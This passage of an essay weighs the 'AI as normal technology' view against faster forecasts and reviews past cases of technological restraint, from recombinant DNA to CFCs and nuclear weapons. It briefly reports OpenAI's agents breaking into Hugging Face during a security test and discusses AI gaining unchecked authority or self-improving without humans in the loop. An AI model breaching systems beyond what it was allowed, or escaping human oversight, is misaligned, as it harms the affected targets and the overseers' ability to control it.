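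They therefore prefer preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents (resilience) to preventing people from building or sharing dangerous models (restriction). They would counter phishing, for example, with email filters, browser protections and staff training, since a model that can write ordinary business emails can also write deceptive ones. Narayanan adds that restriction makes shocks more sudden. Defenders can practise on weak attacks if weak models spread first, but they may face a strong model without any practice if a government keeps models scarce and the restrictions later fail.

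This argument depends more on the speed of research than its proponents allow. Practice against weak models helps only if defenders can use what they learn before strong models arrive. If AI software doubled every three months, a bank that took a year to replace its security systems would be four doublings behind when it finished.

### How factories adopted the electric motor

The standard precedent for slow adoption is the electrification of American factories. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity at first replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings.

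Inventors had the electric dynamo in the 1870s, but factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it, according to the economic historian Paul David, whose finding DeLong summarises in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's 1990 paper, reports that electricity supplied about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899 and 50% around 1920.

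The precedent shows that even a much better technology can take decades to pay off if people have to rebuild everything around it. AI may need less rebuilding. A factory owner had to buy motors, rewire the plant and often move to a new building, while an office worker can open a chatbot on a computer the company already owns. The IMF (2025) says AI's contribution to productivity has been modest so far, and thinks that AI, like steam and electricity, needs new ways of organising work. But based on the experience with computers, the IMF expects the benefits to arrive faster than they did with earlier technologies of this kind.

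### Do the most eager adopters set the pace?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It also disputes the slow-adoption argument for existing AI, because it thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones determine the pace.

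A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its systems and train its staff, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a patient without telling the hospital. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It argues that people can fit AI into existing jobs because it works somewhat like a human assistant. Electric motors did not fit into existing factories nearly as well, which is the main reason to doubt the comparison between them and AI.

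Its members also deny that self-driving cars reveal a limit on how fast anyone can learn from the real world. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so self-driving cars may have taken two decades mainly because AI needed so much data. If future AI learns from fewer examples, it will need fewer years on the road.

Their most important point is that adoption by three groups matters most in their scenario: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are good at using AI, face little regulation and have no particular reason to wait, so AI could transform AI research long before it transforms hospitals. In a survey they cite, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had also signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

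Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but few of them may use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a medical survey in which most doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

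The gap between 12% and 76% suggests that survey results depend heavily on what counts as use. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about hospitals, where malpractice law and professional rules discourage doctors from handing decisions to AI. But these figures are not evidence against the argument about AI companies, which don't need patients, doctors or regulators to change before they automate their own research.

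### How much work involves AI?

The two groups draw different conclusions from the same survey of American adults. In August 2024, 40% of adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That would mean an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it.

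Two years after the first mass-market products, the share of adults using generative AI was twice the share using personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that early computers were expensive and that their owners may have used them for many more hours than people use generative AI. The AI Futures Project considers hours a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. Hours of use are a better measure of AI's effect on the economy than the share of adults using it, but a poor measure of its influence on a few important decisions.

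In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If AI were already transforming most jobs, growth should be well above that, but AI could still be having a modest effect. Even the top estimate from 2024, spread over two years, adds less than half a percentage point a year, which normal changes in productivity growth can easily hide.

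Later figures may be just as hard to interpret. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) write that an invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it. After that, output per hour stays higher, but its growth slows again. Other technologies raise growth for longer, especially if they change how people innovate. Baily and colleagues are uncertain which pattern generative AI will follow.

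In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Vinsel (2026) finds people's adoption of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring. He may be right about most users, but neither his observation nor the productivity figures would show whether work inside AI companies was speeding up. Each leading AI company had only a few thousand employees in February 2026, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. Their work could speed up tenfold without visibly affecting national productivity.

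### What would change Narayanan's mind?

Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, discussed this blind spot with Narayanan in April 2025. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, they tried to work out what evidence would settle their disagreement. Cotra said Narayanan was asking when AI will have spread to every job, which depends on the most cautious users, while she was asking where its first explosive effects will appear. She expected harmful uses to come early, because the people behind them ignore the rules that slow everyone else.

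Narayanan named several results that would count against his view. One is a useful skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, that AI learns mostly in a laboratory and then performs reliably in the world. Another is a general assistant that can send emails and book flights well enough for people to want it. He said the appearance of one in 2025 or 2026 would be "a big shift". By December 2026 OpenAI was selling assistants that send email and make purchases through a user's accounts, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). These assistants come close to what he described, but they must also be reliable to meet his test, and sales alone can't establish that.

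He also said he would reconsider if better AI helped attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity. He wanted to measure this with regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the one-off contest that DARPA, the US military research agency, concluded in 2016. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows that AI can attack well, but a single break-in doesn't show how the balance between attackers and defenders is changing.

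Cotra then asked Narayanan to imagine that he could see everything happening inside AI companies, and that AI systems there were rapidly gaining authority across many kinds of work, leading teams, deciding what to buy and moving large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

By late 2026, AI companies had handed over a lot of work to AI, but apparently not that kind of authority. In May, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that the companies were close to automating their research cycle, with people still in the loop. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its research work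 AI does at different levels of autonomy. Narayanan noted in September that the highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, was still at zero.

His condition therefore looks partly met. AI does much more of the work than it did in 2025, but nobody has shown publicly that it leads teams or controls budgets. Because Anthropic redacted METR's best evidence, outsiders also still lack the view inside that Cotra asked him to imagine.

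Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 in *Automating AI Research* that within a year or two an AI model might train its successor from start to finish, probably a small model first. But an AI that can do the engineering won't necessarily have better ideas. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run experiments on large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the resulting models very different in nature.

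### How Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and did not expect it to lead to superintelligence. But they accepted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan was presenting the framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

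In September 2026 he argued that Anthropic's chart did not show such a break. He pointed to software, where a year earlier many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they deliver software only moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI research to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task while people do the hard-to-define work between tasks.

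METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which is larger than his "moderately" implies. But it is far from an explosion and is compatible with his view that human judgment holds the process back.

He also wrote that this human bottleneck helps people stay in control, and that "full RSI", recursive self-improvement without people in the loop, could break it. He thinks regulating this closed loop is more important and practical than regulating how much compute a company uses. Such regulation would limit how companies develop AI, regardless of what they later sell. So the best-known defender of the slow-adoption view now thinks society might have to prevent one kind of development, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that deployment is what matters.

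Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation in November to study these questions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think human institutions will limit the pace of social change. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. They call resilience the most neglected defence today and want it to become central. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

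### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. It grew out of a two-day workshop where members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they can do, but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. They also agree that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, its effects will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say their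 framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

A remaining question is whether a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast it develops. *AI 2027* argues that automated research could produce it in the lab first. Adoption figures from offices and hospitals can't settle this dispute, because it is about development.

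Both sides also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave much earlier dates, so at least some of them no longer hold this view.

Whatever their timelines, both sides want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that understand what AI companies are doing. They oppose giving today's AI control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They also agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. People who expect slow adoption therefore have the same reason as everyone else to want outsiders to be able to see what AI companies are doing, because their forecast could fail inside those companies without anyone outside noticing.

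### How well does AI do real work?

Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that tests exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but practicing law doesn't consist of answering exam questions. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) designed the *Remote Labor Index* to be more realistic. They give AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, and count how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

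Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 managed it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic gives about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is strong evidence that AI is getting better at paid work as well as exams. It also weakens the case for expecting slow adoption, since AI that delivers a finished project needs much less from its user than AI that helps with one step. But a client would still have been worse off with the AI on nearly three projects in five, and might not have known which ones without paying an expert to check.

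The research organisation Epoch AI got less impressive results when it tested AI on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

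The two results fit Narayanan's prediction that AI will take over whatever people can specify. A freelance project usually comes with a brief describing what the client wants. An Epoch researcher often has to decide what is worth finding out, and the models were weak at that. However, this pattern from late 2026 may not last. The index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, so it is a poor basis for predicting what AI will be unable to do in a decade.

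Organisations may also change more slowly than AI improves, because they have to decide who is liable for mistakes, who checks the work and which jobs to redesign. The slow growth in productivity is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that the best models are only a few weeks old.

### Is a gradual change easier to reverse?

Slow adoption helps most when harm appears early. Suppose AI spreads through an industry at the pace electric power spread through American factories, going from 5% of the work to 50% in about 21 years. If a government noticed a harm at 5% and took five years to ban AI from that work, AI's share would by then be about 10% on the usual S-shaped curve, and the ban would disrupt a tenth of the industry. If AI instead went from 5% to 50% in five years, the same ban would disrupt half the industry.

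Slow adoption leaves time to correct obvious mistakes, but some harms appear only when many people use a technology, as traffic jams do with cars. If the harm from AI became visible only at 50% adoption, slow adoption would not reveal it at a lower level of use. Suppliers, schools and employers would have 21 years to adapt to AI instead of five, so people could become more dependent on it before they saw a reason to object, and going back would be harder.

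Narayanan himself expects this kind of dependence. Cotra asked him whether companies might have to let AI make their strategic decisions because all their competitors did, leaving human chief executives in charge in name only. He said the world was "definitely" heading that way, over decades, and compared AI to the internet, saying it would be absurd to run a company without it today. He doubted that this was a safety risk, because people's jobs would keep shifting to what AI can't do. But if he is right about the internet comparison, companies will find AI too costly to give up, however slowly they adopted it, just as factories didn't return to overhead shafts once they had electrified.

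Slow institutions can also delay a reversal. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI might take another ten to remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, even though failing to modernise has been enormously expensive. They use this example to show why new technology spreads slowly, but it also shows that an organisation may keep an old system long after its faults are obvious.

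Narayanan and his colleagues claim that adoption gives people many chances to shape the outcome, but not that it will be reversible. For example, a hospital can restrict AI to second opinions, or a court can refuse to accept an AI risk score. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI could also develop in different directions, and that too much research now aims to replace workers rather than help them work better together. These are all forms of steering, which the bobsled view allows, but Narayanan and his colleagues are more confident that people will have time to do it.

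These chances to intervene do little about harm that occurs before a product reaches the public. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, before any hospital or bank had adopted them. Model weights could also be stolen before adoption. In such cases, slow adoption would limit how many systems the AI could reach through its ordinary users, but the damage would depend mainly on how secure the AI company and the targets were.

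Cotra asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial showed that AI could guide random high-school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather screen orders for the necessary materials, and considered a pause one of the least effective remedies. But he could support some form of pause if the evidence were compelling and open-weight models were too weak to give attackers the same help. The second condition becomes harder to meet as open-weight models catch up.

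Slow adoption makes C(t), the burden of stopping AI development, rise more slowly, because fewer people lose out from a pause when less work depends on AI. But it can also hold down W(t), the burden that governments and companies would accept, because fewer people see the technology's dangers for themselves. A society that adopts AI slowly could therefore have many years in which a pause would be bearable and still not order one.

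## Which past technologies were slowed, stopped or given up?

Governments and scientists have suspended promising research, dismantled weapons and removed a profitable chemical from refrigerators worldwide. They have also failed to stop technologies they feared. Restraint is usually easiest before anyone depends on a technology, harder when rival countries are competing to build it, and hardest when the public already uses it.

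### Before wide use

The best-known pause in science concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a tumour virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium used in laboratories that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be sure his staff were safe. By summer 1973 other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the genes worked there.

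On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it, although many scientists protested. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of them agreed to resume the work under strict rules.

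The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. The riskier experiments required sealed laboratories, or bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside. The full pause had lasted about seven months. The NIH could amend the rules as researchers gained experience, and within a few years researchers had learned that the danger was small.

The pause worked partly because the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold the money. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) adds that the scientists won the public's trust by warning about their own work, and that they settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. They also expected to resume the work soon. Alexander Capron, a participant, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that those attending were mostly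 excited about doing the work. Companies had little at stake yet. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976.

Berg doubted in 2004 that the same approach would settle newer disputes, because many of them involve economic self-interest or deep conflicts of values. Disputes over AI involve both. The scientists of 1974 also never had to give up anything for good, so we don't know whether they would have obeyed a permanent ban.

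Human cloning comes closer to a permanent halt. After researchers near Edinburgh announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* describes how WIRED magazine kept telling readers between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was coming anyway. On its February 2001 cover, WIRED predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months. The physicist Richard Seed said that if he didn't do it, someone else would.

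Nobody has publicly presented a cloned child. Karpf thinks the predictions that human cloning was inevitable ignored how laboratories work. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts, so a secret project would need a whole team willing to deceive its university for years and risk their careers. Biology was also an obstacle, but probably not the only one, since researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018. The case is good evidence that people can be confident and wrong about which technologies are inevitable. It is weaker evidence about AI, because there was little demand for human clones.

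A similar norm against heritable gene editing, which changes genes that children will pass on, failed at least once. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. He had kept the work quiet until after the twins were born, so the condemnation and prison sentence came too late to prevent it. The norm probably discouraged others, but they also had little to gain, because doctors already had safer ways to prevent parents from passing on HIV.

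The US nuclear-powered aircraft differs from the other cases because the government gave it up mainly because it didn't work. Since 1946, the Air Force had wanted a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. Engineers never found a way to protect the crew from the reactor without making the plane too heavy. In the 1950s they flew a bomber 47 times with a working reactor on board, but the reactor did not drive the engines. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion. By then, long-range missiles and mid-air refuelling could do most of the job. The decision shows that a government can end a large military project at the height of the Cold War, but AI companies are not facing that kind of technical failure.

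A newer case, mirror bacteria, is still undecided. These would be synthetic organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses, and many immune defences might not recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against building them, including some who had spent years working towards them. Two of the scientists write in Think Global Health that someone could build such organisms within 10 to 30 years. A UNESCO committee has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reports that preventing their creation is proving harder than one might think, even though nobody has a product to defend.

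### During competition

The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to slow nuclear weapons before they existed by persuading other physicists to keep their work on fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that Szilárd's efforts had at best limited success. Secrecy also failed later, when Soviet spies got information out of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

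In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of the world's uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Historians blame the plan's failure on growing hostility between the two countries, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet government also saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. In 2026 China's commerce ministry made a similar complaint about Amodei's slowdown plan.

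Some later agreements did work. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Fallout from earlier tests had alarmed the public, and each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. France and China did not sign, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* points out that the ban redirected the arms race without ending it, because the signatories could still test underground.

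The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, aims to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. According to Hatz, one work in the review argues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from limiting the spread. In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Inspectors helped, as did American promises to defend allies that stayed without them.

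South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, which is still enough for a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than people expected, but no great power has given them up entirely.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, making and storing such weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist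 defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the programme in 1992.

This is the clearest warning for anyone designing an AI treaty, because a superpower broke an important promise for about two decades and mostly hid the breach. The United States suspected cheating but did not restart its own programme. It could hold back because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that considered AI decisive would find it much harder to keep its promise while a rival was breaking its own.

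Inspections help enforce bans. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit chemical plants and weapons stores. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member countries had declared. Even so, Syria used nerve gas in 2017, after it had supposedly given up its supply.

Encryption is a rare case of governments trying to hold back software. *Restricting dangerous research*, a review of past limits on science, covers it alongside nuclear, chemical and biological work. For decades the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries. The government investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case, and by 2000 it had lifted most of the restrictions. Open-weight models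 could spread the same way, but training a frontier model takes a data centre, whereas anyone could write and run encryption on an ordinary computer.

### After wide use

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam around the world. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. At first it required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs, but governments tightened it several times, ending production in rich countries by 1996 and almost everywhere by 2010.

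A few large companies dominated the market and could earn money from replacement chemicals. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to switch. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they noticed unexpected emissions of one CFC, and other researchers later traced much of this pollution to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. The ozone layer will still need decades to recover because CFCs released long ago remain in the air.

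Leaded petrol shows how a pause can fail. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run more smoothly. After several refinery workers died of lead poisoning, the American supplier suspended sales in 1925. A government committee found no clear danger to the public, but its study lasted only months, which was too short to detect harm that builds up over years. Sales resumed in 1926.

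Serious cuts to lead in petrol began only in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet new pollution rules. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Drivers barely noticed the change because their fuel and cars stayed almost the same. Even so, the phase-out took about half a century, and many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

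Of these examples, blocking nuclear power caused the largest losses. The research group AI Impacts' summary of several case studies, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, estimates that some countries gave up tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives by blocking it, partly because coal pollution kills people. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to phase it out after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023. In the United States, safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.

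Nuclear plants got cheaper until about 1970 as companies built more of them. When construction slowed, companies learned less about how to build plants cheaply and safely, which made the next ones harder to justify. Limiting the use of a technology can therefore also slow its development. AI Impacts is unsure how far this holds for AI, because companies may be able to build dangerous systems without selling them to many people.

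The opposition also varied by country. France got most of its electricity from reactors, while neighbouring Italy had none. A country can also reverse its policy, as Belgium did in 2025 when its parliament repealed a law to phase out nuclear power.

### Cars, electricity and Japan's guns

Some technologies were never reversed. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars from its roads in 1900, and its voters repeatedly refused to let them in until 1925, by which time cars were common elsewhere and the canton wanted visitors. No country has given up cars, although traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide. Governments instead require seat belts, driving licences and cleaner engines. No industrial country has given up electricity either.

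Japan probably controlled guns and stopped improving them, though writers on technology often cite it as a country that gave them up. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized the account that Japanese armies used large numbers of firearms in the 16th century and that their rulers then returned to the sword for about 250 years. Historians dispute this account. The Tokugawa government licensed gunsmiths and limited who could own guns, but regional lords kept arsenals and many farmers kept guns to protect their crops. A long peace also left armies with little reason to buy better guns, so the case should not count as a country giving up a weapon it needed.

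### How AI compares

In this table, "suppliers" means the organisations able to provide the technology or an essential part of it.

| Technology | Military or commercial value | Number of suppliers | Ease of detection | Available substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High, but years away | Many laboratories, one main funder in the US | Hard | Other research in the meantime | Seven-month pause, then rules |
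| Human cloning | Low | Few expert teams | Hard before a birth | Fertility treatment | No confirmed births |
| Heritable gene editing | Low so far | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Embryo screening in most cases | Three known births, then a prison sentence |
| Nuclear aircraft | Moderate, military | Two governments | Easy in flight | Missiles, refuelling in mid-air | US gave up in 1961 |
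| Nuclear weapons | Very high, military | One country in 1945, nine now | Easy for tests, harder for hidden plants | None as powerful | Slower spread, fewer warheads |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain, military | Several governments | Hard | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Ban, with large-scale cheating |
| CFCs | High, commercial | A few large companies | Easy in the air | Good | Nearly complete reversal |
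| Leaded petrol | Moderate, commercial | Few makers of the additive | Easy | Good | Reversal for cars by 2021 |
| Nuclear power | High, commercial | Few reactor builders | Very easy | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Reversal in some countries |
| Cars | Very high, both | Many | Very easy | Partial | Regulation, no reversal |
| Electricity | Very high, both | Many | Easy | Poor | Regulation, no reversal |
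| Frontier AI | Very high, both | Few companies, mostly in the US | Fairly easy for large training runs, hard for copies | Older models for most uses | Undecided |

AI's value is the factor least favourable to slowing it. Like cars and electricity, AI is useful to nearly every business and to armed forces. Nuclear fission also has commercial and military uses, but a power company could not quickly earn back the cost of a reactor. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that an AI company can train and sell a model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians will find AI harder to restrict than nuclear power. Anthropic's losses and large spending commitments make it uncertain when it will break even, but its revenue has arrived sooner than a reactor's would.

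AI has few major suppliers, which makes restraint look much more feasible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that most frontier development takes place in the United States, so one government could pause a large part of it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the specialised supply chain for chips gives governments considerable leverage. CFCs are the closest match, since a few large companies dominated that market too. The comparison does not hold for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can supply them.

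Detection has a mixed entry because training an AI model is very different from copying one. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a plan in which governments would track AI chip production and gather all large groups of chips in monitored data centres, while people could still use existing models. Inspectors should be able to find a large data centre at least as easily as a nuclear plant, but finding out what its chips are doing is harder. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors face the same problem with biological weapons, because the equipment for making a vaccine can also make a weapon.

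Whether AI has a substitute depends on what governments ask people to give up. Under a pause in development, people could keep ChatGPT and it would just change less often, according to *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online material for a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. If governments withdrew AI altogether, the only substitute would be human labour, which might not be enough for an army whose rival kept its AI.

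AI's outcome is undecided, and no other technology in the table has the same combination of traits. AI is valuable like electricity, has few suppliers like CFCs, and could be misused in secret as easily as biological weapons. This combination favours restraint more than the history of electricity suggests, if governments act through the suppliers while there are still few of them.

### What can a list of cases prove?

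The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected the largest set of examples. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that history contains far more restraint than people remember, because weapons that were never built get little attention. Edward Teller, for example, planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. Maas also lists Soviet plans for an early internet, American weather control in Vietnam, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered.

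He thinks people also undercount cases of restraint because, when a government abandons a technology, they later assume it would never have worked. Sometimes they are right, but in some cases the government was concerned about risk, treaties or public opinion.

His argument shows that the count is too low, but it doesn't show how common restraint is. Maas lists about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more study. If half of them hold up, countries and companies held back on 80 technologies. That would be 40% of the total if they seriously considered 200 technologies with similar promise, but 1% if they considered 8,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because nobody has a full list of the technologies that people considered.

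The list can also include too much. Maas counts the flying shuttle, a weaving device that nobody invented for thousands of years, as a delay, but people can't restrain a technology they haven't thought of. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a taste for petrol engines, which buyers saw as more masculine, although poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. He also takes the story of Japan's gun ban as fact.

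Other researchers face the same selection problem. AI Impacts keeps a stricter list in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which includes a case only if someone could have gained a lot from a technology and held back because of harm to others. The nuclear aircraft would not count under this rule. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) studies why organisations abandoned particular AI systems, and finds its cases by searching a database of AI incidents for words such as "scrapped" and "halted". This is a sensible way to learn the reasons, but it can't measure how often developers give up, because the search targets only abandoned systems.

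The strongest counter-argument is that people restrained only technologies they could do without. Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, makes this case in an essay that Drago quotes at length in *Technocalvinism*. Mechanize argues that countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal and gas. It says the true test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. Drago replies that nobody could disprove this theory, because Mechanize can call any technology that people build decisive and say that any they don't build wasn't important enough.

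Researchers can avoid this trap by estimating a technology's value without looking at whether anyone built it. AI Impacts, which tries to do this, estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year for $1 billion to $10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and campaigners has stopped most experiments. In the covid pandemic, deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines might have saved thousands of lives by speeding up approval. Medical ethics committees rarely allow such trials, and the first one for a covid vaccine came after several vaccines had been approved.

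These examples weaken the claim that people always pursue valuable technologies. But AI Impacts admits that most of the benefit would have gone to the public, so no company stood to make trillions of dollars from these technologies. It expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create. The narrower claim that companies have rarely given up a large profit without a substitute to sell therefore still holds.

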